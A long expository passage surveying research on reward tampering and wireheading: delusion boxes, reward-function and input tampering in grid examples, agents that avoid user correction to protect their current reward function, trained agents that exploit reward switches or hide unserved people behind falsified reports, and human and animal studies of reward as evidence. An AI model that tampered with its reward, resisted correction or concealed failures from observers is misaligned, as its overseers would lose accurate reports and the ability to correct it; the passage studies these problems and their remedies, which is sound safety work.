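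Other remedies change what the agent's reward depends on. In later work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues describe design principles that give an agent no reason to tamper as a means to its goal. Cohen objects that their remedy for tampering with a reward function's inputs works only if the agent already has an accurate model of its environment, and that designers cannot write such a model by hand for anything as complicated as the real world.

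## Basing reward on what the agent believes about the world

Designers do not have to write the agent's model by hand if the agent can learn one. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed that an agent first infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then compute its utility from the state of that model. A house robot of this kind would use its camera to work out where the crumbs are. Its utility would depend on where it believes they are, so a picture of a clean floor would have no value in itself.

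Hibbard got the idea from thinking about his own motives. While he was writing, he could not see or hear his dogs, but he was confident, based on his mental model of the house, that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared whether they were. A film on television that evening would change what he saw but not what he believed about the dogs, because he would know it was make-believe.

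### Why the delusion box loses its appeal

Hibbard's agent spends a training period learning about its environment. It then adopts the single model q that best explains its history h, which is the one with the highest P(h | q) × P(q), where simpler models have a higher prior. The model contains hidden states z that the observations reveal only in part, so the utility of a history is an average over them:

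u(h) = sum over z of P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

The history has to include the agent's actions, because an agent that kept no record of switching on a delusion box would mistake the box's output for evidence about the world.

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the environment contains a variable that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it has correctly predicted the next value. It can be certain on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so its average utility is

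3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.875

The agent can also overwrite its observation with any value. If it always does this, it has to guess the variable's real value on every step and its average utility falls to 0.5, so it leaves the observation alone. If its utility had depended on the observation instead of the variable, it could have scored 1 on every step by making the observation match its prediction.

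In the other example, the agent never observes the variable that matters and must infer it from two others. All three variables follow a fixed cycle, with a 1% chance of a disturbance at each step. An agent that blocked its view could predict from memory for a while, but its estimate would get worse with every step.

The box offers no benefit in these examples because, in the model, the agent's own action causes the faked observation. Using the box also deprives the agent of real observations it needs to act well. However, Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything. Such an agent would have no motive either to use the box or to avoid it.

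The harder problem is stating the utility function. The designer must write it before the agent has a model, so it can only be a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent must then find a match in its learned model. Exactly one variable fits in Hibbard's examples, but several or none might fit in a real model. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write usable descriptions, and accepts that the agent fails if they don't. He demonstrates the result with two examples but does not prove it for any broad class of agents.

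Hibbard replies to the worry that the agent's model may be wrong in a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013). He argues that an agent with a bad model will have much simpler problems than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. His argument holds for gross errors, but it doesn't cover a model that predicts almost everything well and is wrong only about small details that nobody checks.

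### When the agent can change the people who judge it

*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) describes an agent that uses its learned model to simulate people and the values they would assign to a course of events. The agent also records the values it computes for its own past actions and learns to predict them along with its other observations. It can then predict how extra computing power would improve its results without simulating a more powerful version of itself. Hibbard compares this to predicting a chess program's rating from how many moves ahead it searches.

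People are now part of the reward channel, and the agent might get more reward by changing them. Hibbard sees a dilemma over which moment's human values the agent should use. If it uses the values people hold at the time of each action, it can follow those values as they develop, but it gains from making people easier to please. Using the values people hold at one fixed moment removes that incentive, but the designers would want to update those values over the years, and the agent might remove the instruction to update them.

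He chooses the developing values and adds a check. For each past action, the agent compares two valuations of the same events:

δ = (value to people as they are later) − (value to people as they were just before the action)

If δ is positive, the action scores 0. The strictest version of the rule allows no increase at any later time, while looser versions limit the average or the trend.

Suppose a homeowner would rate a dusty house at 0.4, but would rate it at 0.9, still dusty, after a week of the robot's reassurances. Then δ is 0.5 and the reassurances score 0. Forcing heroin on someone who then came to approve of it would also fail the test. But the rule treats every influence that raises people's ratings as corruption, so talking someone into trying the strawberries they later love would fail too, as would helping a depressed owner recover and take more pleasure in the house. The rule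 also compares people before and after an action, not with and without it, so the robot can lose credit because of changes it did not cause.

The check applies only to past actions, so the agent has to generalise from them to future ones. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent will generalise correctly, and suggests that designers may have to rely on statistical confidence instead.

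### Changing the reward function or changing what it reads

Everitt and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of reward tampering and treat Hibbard's proposal as a remedy for one of them. *Reward function tampering* changes the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains it. For example, a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent might use it to set its own score. *Input tampering* instead changes the information that reaches the program. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have reached its destination. The house robot would tamper with its reward function by editing its formula for cleanliness, and with its input by taping a photograph of a clean floor over its camera.

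Designers can run a reward function on any input they like and check the result, but they can't test the link between the world and the camera image this way, because its input is the world itself.

Everitt and colleagues draw *causal influence diagrams* to find out which designs give an agent a motive to tamper. In these networks, squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent rewards, circles represent everything else, and arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a motive to influence something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee a motive, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. If every path from the thing to a reward passes through the agent's later decisions, the agent can only want to make the thing more informative.

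An ordinary agent's action can affect its future reward function, which in turn affects its future reward, so the agent may have a motive to change the function.

### Rocks and diamonds

The main example in that work is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds toward a goal area. At each step the agent receives

r̂ = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + k × (rocks in the goal area)

where each of the numbers d and k is either 1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, which means d = 1 and k = −1, but the program starts by rewarding rocks instead. If the agent walks over the user's square, both numbers change to the intended values. Two other squares each flip one of the numbers. The agent can therefore accept correction, avoid it or rewrite the function itself. The table shows what an optimal agent of each design does.

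| Design | What it tries to maximise | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The signal that future reward functions will produce | Sets d and k to 1, then collects both rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, considering later changes | Today's function, knowing that its later actions will follow later functions | Avoids the user and both switches, and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignoring later changes | Today's function, planning as if it would never change | Does not avoid the user or use the switches, and collects diamonds |
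| Direct learning | The intended reward, inferred from what the user provides | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual function | The function that a fixed safe policy would have led to | Predicts the user's correction and collects diamonds |

In *current-function optimisation*, the agent scores every future it considers with the reward function it has now. Setting k to 1 tomorrow doesn't make tomorrow's rocks more valuable by today's function, so the agent lacks the standard agent's motive to rewrite its function. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves.

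But if its function does change, the agent will pursue something else and may remove the rocks it has just delivered. If it plans for this, it will protect its present function from changes, including changes by the user. Hibbard's 2012 paper similarly shows that an agent that judges possible changes to itself by its present utility function will keep that function, provided that it changes itself only for a strict gain and that nothing outside it can read or alter its program. This stability prevents the agent from coming to value delusion, but also makes it resist correction.

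An agent that plans as if its reward function would never change has no motive to resist correction or to seek it. In the example, it gets the right function because its route passes the user. If the user stood in a distant corner, the agent would presumably go on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues leave the choice between the two versions to the designer, who must decide whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than being able to change it.

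Both versions assume that the reward function is *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. Both also assume that the function scores only the state of the world, not which function is installed. The version that considers later changes must also assume that the function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change it just to learn something from the user's reaction.

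With *direct learning*, the agent infers the intended reward from evidence its user provides, so there is no installed function to tamper with. The same three assumptions apply to that evidence: it affects the world only through the agent, it is not itself part of the reward, and it informs the agent only about the intended reward. Under these assumptions, the agent's only remaining motive for influencing the evidence is to make it more informative. In the grid, the agent visits a trustworthy user and ignores a source it knows to be untrustworthy. It might also interrogate the user by force. Like any agent that infers its reward, it needs a designer to supply the observation model.

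The *counterfactual* agent needs no observation model, because it uses the reward function that its user would have installed under a harmless policy. In the grid, that policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent still needs all three assumptions about the reward function, and it has an incentive to learn more about what would have happened under the harmless policy. Users must also update reward functions the same way in the actual and imagined situations. This design can miss corrections that only the agent's real behaviour would prompt. For example, an owner who had never seen the robot use bleach on a carpet might not have thought to forbid it.

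Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. The agent would learn the reward by one of the last two methods, but plan as if its learning process would never change. If that process went wrong, the user could replace it, and the agent would have no motive to interfere.

### Fake diamonds on the camera lens

Even a correct reward function that nobody can change may receive false information. In another version of the grid, the agent and its reward function share a camera that shows only the four squares above and to the right of the agent. The function counts the diamonds in the latest picture of the goal area. When the agent steps on a certain square, it tapes a small picture of a diamond over part of the lens. On another square, it tapes on a picture of a rock. The pictures stay on the lens as the agent moves, and if it tries to add a fifth, they all come off.

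A standard agent covers the lens with four fake diamonds and walks to the goal area. The function counts diamonds there, although the agent has moved no real ones.

A belief-based reward function takes the agent's belief state as input instead of the picture. The lens is clean at first, so the agent can see where the real diamond is. Its predictive model must then forecast later pictures, including any taken after the tape comes off. A model that lost track of the diamond while the lens was covered would get these wrong, so training favors a model that represents the tape and the diamond separately.

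Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.02 to the real diamond being in the goal area, and the reward function returns this probability. The agent receives 0.02 whether the lens is clean or has four fake diamonds taped to it, so it has to push the real diamond to the goal area to get more reward.

This depends on the tape coming off. If the tape permanently covered the whole lens, the model would have no more reason to remember the diamond than the crumbs under the rug. Observations must sometimes reveal progress on the task, and Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function can encourage this by giving reward only when it is clear that the agent has finished. For example, a robot that got no reward for floors it had not inspected would have a reason to lift the rug.

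They also consider giving the reward function the agent's whole history of actions and observations. In the grid, such a function could reward only an agent that moved up, then right, and then stopped, which is the right way to deliver the diamond. Such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But a designer who knew the policy could program it directly, so the result shows that a solution exists without giving a practical way to find one.

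### Reading a belief state that keeps changing

The reward function must also interpret the belief state correctly. A learned belief state may consist of thousands of unlabeled numbers. If the function wrongly treats some belief states as success, the agent has an incentive to reach those states. Training the function on recorded rewards doesn't solve this, because the function would learn the reward channel's faults along with the task.

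Further training can change how a model encodes its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues give the example of two models that represent 90% confidence in the same state, one as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). If the second model replaced the first and the reward function stayed the same, the function would reward the opposite behaviour.

An agent that foresees this may try to keep its current predictive model, even when a new one would be more accurate, or it may arrange for the reward function to change to match the new model. An agent that ignores future changes to its model has no motive to do either, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The designers then have to keep the reward function matched to the model, because the agent won't.

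### Tests on trained agents

These arguments concern agents that plan optimally, and a trained network may behave differently. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adapts current-function optimisation to standard learning algorithms. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains one copy of the agent with that experience and another without it. It then scores both copies' behaviour using the agent's current reward model and value estimates, and keeps the experience only if training on it does not lower the score.

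In their version of rocks and diamonds, each step gives a true reward of 1 for a diamond in the goal area and −1 for a rock, but a switch raises the observed reward for rocks to 10. The ordinary agent learned to exploit the switch. In all seven environments tested, the new method's final true performance was comparable to that of an agent trained on true rewards.

The method had help from its starting experience, which contained no reward hacking. For the grid tasks, the researchers obtained this experience by removing the switch or its equivalent. One task, Tomato Watering, involves input tampering, because a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. For this task, they also gave the method a model of the environment without the delusion, presumably because an agent that imagined the deluded view would see a field of watered tomatoes and approve of it. The result fits Cohen's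 objection that protection against input tampering requires an accurate model from somewhere.

Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the agent's scores are always within ε of the true return, accepting an experience can lower the true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, and nothing ensures that ε will be small.

Trained agents can also learn to tamper in ways that an optimal agent would barely use. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents three internal needs (to see new views, pick up objects and open doors) and rewarded them for reducing these needs. One action reset all three to zero. This is input tampering because it changes the reward function's inputs without changing the function itself.

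Agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, learned to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in only 2 of 80 runs when they could tamper with their needs by resetting them, compared with 71 of 80 when they could not. The tampering should not have mattered much, because an agent can collect at most 0.75 in relief over an episode, however often it resets its needs. Completing the task could earn more than that in all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, and the best plan resets the needs once or twice and still completes the task. In one configuration, a penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success in every run.

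Unlike a delusion box, the reset did not obscure the agents' view of the maze, so they lost no useful information by tampering. Everitt and colleagues had warned that input tampering becomes more attractive when an agent can corrupt the reward function's input without obscuring its own view. Metoyer's result also shows that removing the motive to tamper from the optimal plan is not enough if the learner never finds that plan.

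### Falsified reports and hidden people

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, compares a judgement based on reports with one based on the state of the world. The title refers to Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should have something like maternal instincts. In Balogh's simulation, people become thirsty and ask for water. The agent has two steps to serve each request, but it can earn more by working on a task of its own. A separate measure scores each action's acceptability from 0 to 1, and the agent may choose only actions that score at least 0.5, if there are any. The designer's grades are 0 for giving someone poisoned water, 0.2 for missing a request and 1 for anything else.

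After training, Balogh introduced a "hide" action, which earns a high reward and leaves a waiting person unserved. In one version, this action always produces a report that all is well, although the person is still visible. In the other, the person disappears from view just before the deadline, so nobody observes the missed request.

An agent whose measure learned from the reports came to treat hiding as perfectly acceptable and did it on almost every step. With falsified reports, it caused 0.264 harmful events per step while the reported figure was zero. With hidden people, it missed 0.240 requests per step that nobody observed. An agent whose measure used the person's state caused 0.012 per step, the unavoidable minimum. This second agent had no rule against hiding, but its definition of harm counted any request that vanished without water as missed.

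The result depends largely on that definition, which amounts to an observation model supplied by the designer, in which people do not stop being thirsty just because they are out of sight. The agent also had a correct model of what its ordinary actions do. Balogh acknowledges that the method would fail if the agent could fake the relief itself, making the person appear to have had a drink.

The description of the state must also include everything that matters. In another test, two people could ask for water at once, but the description recorded only one of them. With two steps left, the agent's measure allowed it to spend one on its own task. This would have been harmless with one person waiting, but with two waiting, the agent had time to serve only one.

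A measure may have to learn from reports as well as from states, so Balogh also worked out how large a share of false reports it can tolerate. Suppose a fraction f of the training signal comes from a source that gives every action a 1. The measure's value for an action with a true grade of g then settles at

(1 − f) × g + f

For a missed request, this is 0.2 + 0.8f, which reaches the threshold of 0.5 when f = 3/8. For poisoning, it is f, which reaches the threshold at 1/2. The measure therefore stays safe as long as the false source supplies less than 3/8 of the signal.

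The simulations matched the formula. At f = 0.25, the measure's values shifted but none of its decisions changed. At f = 0.40, the value for a missed request was converging to 0.52. Each update moved it a tenth of the remaining distance, so it passed 0.5 on the 27th update. At f = 0.55, this took only 11 updates. Harmful choices became noticeable 129 to 535 updates after the value passed 0.5, once the agent had discovered what it was now allowed to do. Monitoring only the harm would therefore have revealed the problem long after the measure had failed.

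The 3/8 figure depends on these grades and this threshold. If the designer had graded a missed request 0.4 instead of 0.2, a false source could have made a missed request acceptable by supplying only one sixth of the signal.

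## Whether people treat reward as evidence

Balogh's agent avoided harm because its designer had defined harm for it. Nobody wrote such a definition for people, yet they often turn down rewards they could easily get. For example, someone who enjoyed a drug may decide never to take it again. De Font-Reaulx thinks this is possible because human brains already treat reward signals as evidence about something else.

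### A simple signal and a worthwhile target

In reinforcement learning, reward corrects the learner's estimates and is also what the learner tries to get. In people, the first role seems to require a signal simple enough for an inborn mechanism to produce, while the second seems to require something a person could sensibly care about. De Font-Reaulx calls this apparent tension the puzzle of reward.

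One solution, *nativism*, identifies reward with the signals that people innately produce in response to *primary reinforcers* such as rich food, sex and injury. If a mouse hears a sound and then finds cheese, the cheese produces a reward and temporal-difference learning raises the value of the sound. A $20 bill gets its value in the same way. De Font-Reaulx objects that nativism makes science and love mere means to more signals from primary reinforcers. It also implies that the best life would consist of pressing a button that maximised the signal. People regard milder versions, such as compulsive doomscrolling, as unhealthy, and can resist them on reflection.

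The *goal-based view* identifies reward with achieving whatever a person has come to want for its own sake, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. This makes it hard to explain where new goals come from. If people learn them, that learning requires a target, which goals were supposed to provide. The view also implies that a mathematician's ambition and the taste of sugar are the same kind of thing, although they work very differently.

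Neither argument is decisive. A defender of the goal-based view could answer that people acquire some goals by imitation or by growing up. The button objection assumes that a creature trained by a signal will want the signal, which is doubtful.

De Font-Reaulx's own view, *evidentialism*, separates the two roles. The signal is inborn and simple, and the target is *basic value*, a hidden quantity that the mind represents and pursues. Basic value corresponds to the true reward r, and reward signals are evidence of it. They are not the only evidence. Someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less, although they have received no new reward signal. (A nativist can explain this too, since the label might lead the person to predict unpleasant signals later.)

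In his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx argues that rational agents estimate what an option is worth from evidence, just as they estimate what it weighs, rather than determining its worth themselves. He also argues that reward signals are not the same as feelings of pleasure, so people don't necessarily feel the signals that train them.

This does not commit him to the view that values exist outside the mind. He imagines Kurt, who pursues holiness. We could explain all of Kurt's behaviour by his estimates of how holy things are, even if nothing is holy.

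### When ordinary learning is enough

In de Font-Reaulx's formal model, the hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u of each step. After moving from state s to s′ by action a and observing o, the agent updates its belief b:

new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(o | s, a, s′, θ)

It then estimates the value of a state by averaging over θ:

estimated value of s = sum over θ of b(θ) × V(s, θ)

where V(s, θ) is the value the state would have if θ were correct. If the model is right and the evidence does not mislead systematically, the belief settles on the true θ.

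A brain may be unable to do this calculation in full, but temporal-difference learning can reach the same values if the signal's errors average out. For a learner with a separate estimate for each state, it is enough that

average of r̂, given s, a and s′ = u(s, a, s′)

Errors in the signals must cancel for each kind of step separately. Suppose a salad and a doughnut are each worth 0.5, but their signals average 0.2 and 0.8. The errors cancel over a lunch that includes both, but the learner will still value the salad at 0.2 and the doughnut at 0.8.

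The result makes evidentialism harder to test. When the condition holds, an evidential learner and an ordinary one reach the same values, so their choices may look alike. The informative cases are those where people know a reward is biased and correct for it.

De Font-Reaulx suggests another possible difference in an online comment under the name paul dfr. An agent that doubts its reward signals should be reluctant to do anything irreversible, because later evidence might show that what it pursued was not valuable. But the agent has this reason to wait only if it expects such evidence to arrive.

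### Ant larvae, drugs and the shortest description

The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell developed a similar account in 2024. They note that people talk about forming beliefs about their values, discovering mistakes and learning more, much as they do with facts. Wentworth and Lorell propose that reward signals are the evidence for these beliefs.

One of their examples is escamoles, a dish of ant larvae. Someone disgusted at the thought of eating escamoles might conclude that they do not value the dish. But people also have a built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouths, which would produce the same disgust. Lorell points out that this aversion explains away much of the disgust, which leaves the person roughly where they started, with less reason to avoid the dish but no new reason to think they will like it.

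*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* applies the same reasoning to a drug rush. People know that drugs interfere with reward, so interference is a more likely cause of the rush than a sudden change in their values. The rush therefore gives them no new information about their values, just as the blue half of the television picture, which comes from a fault in the screen, gives the viewer no new information about the object shown.

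Wentworth and Lorell also have to explain what beliefs about values refer to. They answer that a person's values exist to the extent that a consistent set of values compactly describes the person's reward signals. Harry Potter exists in a similar sense, because although there is no such boy, the text of the books would be much harder to predict without the idea of him. The claim is partly empirical, and they accept that human reward signals might not compress in this way.

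The definition lets Wentworth and Lorell distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs about values. Suppose a viewer notices a feathery patch on a strange object in a video. If earlier frames show the same patch, only the viewer's belief has changed, but if they clearly show a different object, the object has changed. Likewise, someone who thinks they value power may feel unexpectedly squeamish about stepping on others to get it. If they realise that they would always have felt this way, they have learned about their values. Ageing and pregnancy, however, alter the reward signals over long periods, so Wentworth and Lorell count them as changes in values.

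Salt-starved rats are a harder case. Rats find salt unpleasant at first, but rewarding when their bodies run short of it. A commenter argued that the rats had valued a stable internal balance all along. The reply was that this is correct if it compresses the rewards better. For example, if a rat runs short of salt ten times, a history of changing values must list twenty switches, while "salt is good when the body lacks it" covers them all. If the rat runs short only once, neither description is clearly shorter. Pregnancy raises the same difficulty, because we could describe a parent as having one lasting set of values that responds to hormones.

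The two accounts differ over lifelong errors. De Font-Reaulx can say that sugar produces misleading signals throughout a person's life. For Wentworth and Lorell, values are a pattern in the reward signals, so an error that fits the pattern closely enough is part of the person's values. They accept a version of this when they say that human values are what evolution built into human rewards, even if evolution "intended" something else.

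Another commenter imagined a person who has lost all reward signals but has a device for programming new ones. The person would probably try to restore their old excitement at solving problems and disgust at eating bugs, which suggests that their values do not depend on the signals. The reply compared the brain to a messaging service that restores a lost database from a temporary copy. The database is still the normal source of the messages, even if the copy is useful in an emergency. That explains how the person could know what to restore. But the person can't learn anything about their values from signals they chose themselves, just as the house robot learns nothing from a sensor it has jammed.

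### Byrnes's objection

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that Wentworth and Lorell misdescribe the person who rejects a drug. In his view, people react separately to the drug and to the thought of themselves pursuing it, and either can seem good or bad. If both seem good, they say they like the drug and plan to take it again. If the drug seems good but the thought of pursuing it is unpleasant, perhaps for social reasons, they call the craving an intrusion and say the drug is hacking their reward system.

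Wentworth and Lorell think that people first infer that the reward is unreliable and then give it less weight. Byrnes thinks that people first find the idea of pursuing the drug demotivating, and this leads them to call the reward unreliable. His example is an allergy pill that makes someone increasingly tired. At first they may blame the pill, but eventually they just want to sleep and no longer care about their work. The pill is still causing the tiredness, but they have stopped treating the tiredness as something foreign. Byrnes argues more broadly in *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* that intuitions about free will are a poor guide to how urges and self-control work.

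The reply to Byrnes was that the two accounts are mostly compatible. If the drug and the thought of pursuing it produce different rewards, a person will estimate a different value for each. The evidential model can therefore represent the conflict, but this does not settle whether judging a reward to be false causes the change in motivation or results from it.

Byrnes also has an explanation for why people rarely pursue their own reward signals, and it does not treat reward as evidence. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an agent with desires and a separate, simple process that edits them. If an outcome is more rewarding than the agent expected, the process strengthens the desire for whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. If the outcome is less rewarding, the process weakens that desire. On this account, people come to want food and friendship because they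 were thinking about them when the rewards arrived.

For example, a child learns that eating candy predicts certain rewards. Later the child learns that particular brain signals predict the same rewards, but this does not create a craving for the signals. Eating candy already predicts the rewards accurately, so no surprise remains to change what the child craves.

Byrnes expects some wireheading motive to develop, because people sometimes think about the reward itself. He suspects that almost everyone has a weak drive, in which they want more reward if other things are equal, but that almost nobody has a strong one, in which they want nothing else.

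If he is right, people's refusal to spend their lives pressing a button is poor evidence for evidentialism, because an agent whose desires were trained by reward could also refuse without considering what the reward was supposed to measure.

In his account of the rats, part of the brain predicts what a plan will lead to, such as eating salt, and the brainstem rewards the plan if the body is short of salt. The reward therefore depends partly on the animal's prediction. Suppose someone who needs salt believes a cracker is salty and gets a reward for thinking about eating it. If they treated that reward as independent evidence that the cracker was worth eating, they would count their belief that it is salty twice.

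### Two readings of the same rewards

A critic of Wentworth and Lorell argued that the distinction between real and hacked rewards is a matter of choice. If someone enjoys pornography, we could say that an artificial stimulus has hacked their reward system or that the enjoyment reflects their true values. If they lose interest in singing while ill, the illness may have disrupted their rewards, or they may value singing only when healthy. The critic saw no evidence that could decide between these readings.

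The reply was that hidden variables often remain uncertain even after we have observed everything we could. In a simple model of a gas, the temperature determines how widely the particles' velocities vary, but someone who knew every velocity could still only estimate the temperature. Similarly, two people with the same rewards could disagree about their values because they started with different priors.

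But the gas example is much less troubling than the case of values. A million velocity measurements determine the temperature to within about 0.14%, so people with different reasonable priors would almost agree. If two interpretations of the values predict exactly the same rewards, more rewards will never bring their supporters closer to agreement, just as the house robot cannot tell its environment from the mirror image.

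Compression doesn't clearly settle the matter either. A drug that gives a rush with every dose produces a very regular pattern, which we could describe briefly as either a value or a fault. Knowing how the drug acts on the brain isn't enough, since food and friendship act on the brain too. To call the drug's effect a fault, we need some prior view of what the signal should measure.

### Would an evidential agent refuse the drug?

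De Font-Reaulx claims that a rational evidential agent would not wirehead, because wireheading would mean deliberately producing misleading evidence about its own target. He compares a manufactured reward to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its source.

The claim assumes that the observation model accounts for the agent's own interference. Otherwise, an agent that infers its reward may still fake the evidence, as with the chess player. The claim also assumes that the agent does not think it too likely that the signal itself is what has value. A person who believes that only pleasure matters could understand exactly how a drug works and still see nothing false about the pleasure it gives.

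Someone who knows that a drug reward is misleading may still be unable to stop wanting it, just as two equal lines can go on looking unequal after we have measured them. In a chapter on addiction, Holton and Berridge (2014) compare the dopamine system, which is heavily involved in wanting, to perception. People cannot control their dopamine system but may be able to control how it affects their actions, just as they have little control over what they perceive but can often decide how to respond to it. Holton and Berridge also note that an addict's desire for a drug comes to operate independently.

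Suppose a drug always produces a reward signal of 1 but has a true value of 0. A temporal-difference learner that starts at 0, corrects a tenth of its error each time and ignores later consequences will value the drug at 0.65 after ten doses. An ideal evidential agent that then learned the drug was worthless would lower this value directly. A person who learned the same thing may still crave the drug, and the craving and the knowledge may compete for control of behaviour.

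So the claim about wireheading is plausible for an ideal agent with a good observation model, but addiction suggests that people only partly meet this ideal. De Font-Reaulx could answer that drugs disrupt the normal process of valuation. To test how well that process normally works, researchers need cases where a reward report is false but nothing has interfered with the brain.

### Learning from sources that lie

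*Disinformation elicits learning biases*, a study in the journal *eLife*, tested how people learn when they cannot see their true rewards. In its main experiment, 204 participants repeatedly chose between two *bandits*, or slot machines. One paid out on 75% of trials and the other on 25%, but participants did not know these rates. After each choice, one of three computerised sources reported whether the bandit had paid out. The three-star source's reports were always accurate, the two-star source's were accurate 75% of the time, and the one-star source's 50% of the time. The researchers told participants these accuracy rates and quizzed them beforehand.

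Each participant completed eight blocks of 45 trials. Each block had three pairs of bandits, with 15 trials per pair, and each source reported on five of those trials. Participants earned a bonus based on the true payouts, so they had a reason to discount false reports. They chose the better bandit 62% of the time on average, and their accuracy rose by 22 percentage points over the 15 trials.

The table compares the sources. The third column shows how much one reported payout should multiply the odds that the chosen bandit is the better one, for someone who knows the 75% and 25% rates. The fourth shows how much each source's feedback measurably affected whether participants repeated their choice. The last two columns, from a fitted learning model, show how strongly good news raised the tendency to choose a bandit and how strongly bad news lowered it.

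| Source | True reports | Ideal change in odds | Effect on repeating a choice | Learning from good news | Learning from bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three stars | 100% | × 3 | 1.41 | 1.83 | 1.25 |
| Two stars | 75% | × 1.67 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| One star | 50% | × 1 | 0.25 | 0.61 | −0.03 |

People learned more from more credible sources, as an evidential learner should. But they also learned from the one-star source, whose reports carried no information. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to repeat a choice after that source reported a payout than after it reported none, and this reduced their accuracy.

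Participants knew that the 50% source gave false reports half the time, but nobody told them that this made it useless, and some may not have worked that out. An earlier experiment with 104 participants found no evidence of learning from a 50% source. It used only one pair of bandits per block, so participants had less to keep track of. The extra mental effort in the main experiment may have made the useless reports harder to ignore.

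The main experiment also compared two kinds of Bayesian learner with the fitted learning model, which updates choices directly instead of tracking probabilities. The fitted model described 71% of participants better than a Bayesian learner that used the stated credibilities. When the Bayesian learner could use mistaken estimates of credibility instead, the figure fell to 54%, which is not significantly different from an even split. Many participants may therefore have reasoned in a roughly Bayesian way, but with a wrong observation model.

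Some of the other errors fit neither Bayesian learner. People learned more from good news than from bad, whereas both Bayesian learners predicted the reverse. They may have dismissed unwelcome reports as lies, though a habit of repeating earlier choices could explain part of the pattern. The bias toward good news was stronger for the unreliable sources in both experiments when measured relative to how much people learned overall, but only in the earlier experiment when measured in absolute terms. The three-star source also influenced participants more when its report came just after an unreliable source's report about the same pair.

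People also seemed to judge reports individually. If a bandit pays out 75% of the time and the two-star source describes the result, a report of a payout is true with probability 0.9, but a report of no payout is true with probability only 0.5. Participants gave more weight to reports that were more likely to be true, even after the researchers allowed for the source's overall credibility, and the effect was larger than the Bayesian learners predicted. The researchers calculated these probabilities from the real payout rates, which participants could only estimate. The house robot judges readings the same way, by how well they fit everything else it knows. This method has the same weakness here, giving too little weight to a report that is true but surprising.

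The lies in that experiment were random, whereas *Biased Misinformation Distorts Beliefs* (Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, 2025) studied sources that systematically favoured good or bad reports. People could tell these sources from unbiased ones and adjusted for the bias, but not fully. After encountering biased sources, they also began to see bias in accurate ones. They prioritised learning about the sources over learning which options were valuable, and performed worse as a result.

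These experiments show that people can treat a report of reward as evidence and discount it, at least partly, when they know its source is unreliable. But the reports were symbols on a screen (a dollar sign or a sad face), and participants knew their real payment depended on something else. A false dollar sign is probably much easier to discount than the sweetness of sugar.

### Dopamine and hidden states

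Recording dopamine neurons is a more direct way to test how the brain handles reward. Their activity closely resembles the correction term in temporal-difference learning, rising when a reward is better than expected and falling when it is worse. Researchers can therefore use dopamine responses to infer what an animal expected.

In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors Reflect Hidden-State Inference across Time*, Starkweather, Babayan and colleagues (2017) gave mice an odour followed by water after a variable delay. In one task the water always came, and the mice's dopamine response to it was weaker after longer delays, as if they increasingly expected it. In the other task, 10% of trials had no water, and the response grew with the delay.

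A hidden state explains the difference. In the second task, a waiting mouse cannot tell whether the water is late or will never come. If there are four equally likely delays, the probability that water is coming falls from 90% to 69% once three of the four times have passed without any. Water that arrives at the last possible time is therefore more surprising. The dopamine responses fit a learner that tracks this probability as part of a belief state.

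The size of a reward can also be evidence of a hidden state. Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018), in *Belief State Representation in the Dopamine System*, trained mice on blocks of trials with either small or large rewards, then introduced intermediate ones. Suppose the usual rewards are 1 and 10. A mouse that gets 3 will probably infer that it is in a small-reward block, where 3 is better than expected, while a mouse that gets 8 will probably infer that it is in a large-reward block, where 8 is worse than expected. A reward of 8 can therefore produce a smaller dopamine response than a reward of 3. In the experiment, the measured responses did not simply rise with reward size.

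So the brain does use rewards to infer things it cannot observe. But in both experiments, the hidden state mattered because it predicted more water, so an ordinary POMDP agent that took every reward at face value would make the same inferences. An evidential agent would also consider whether the water was as good as it tasted, which the mice had no reason to doubt.

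## Language models trained on fallible ratings and tests

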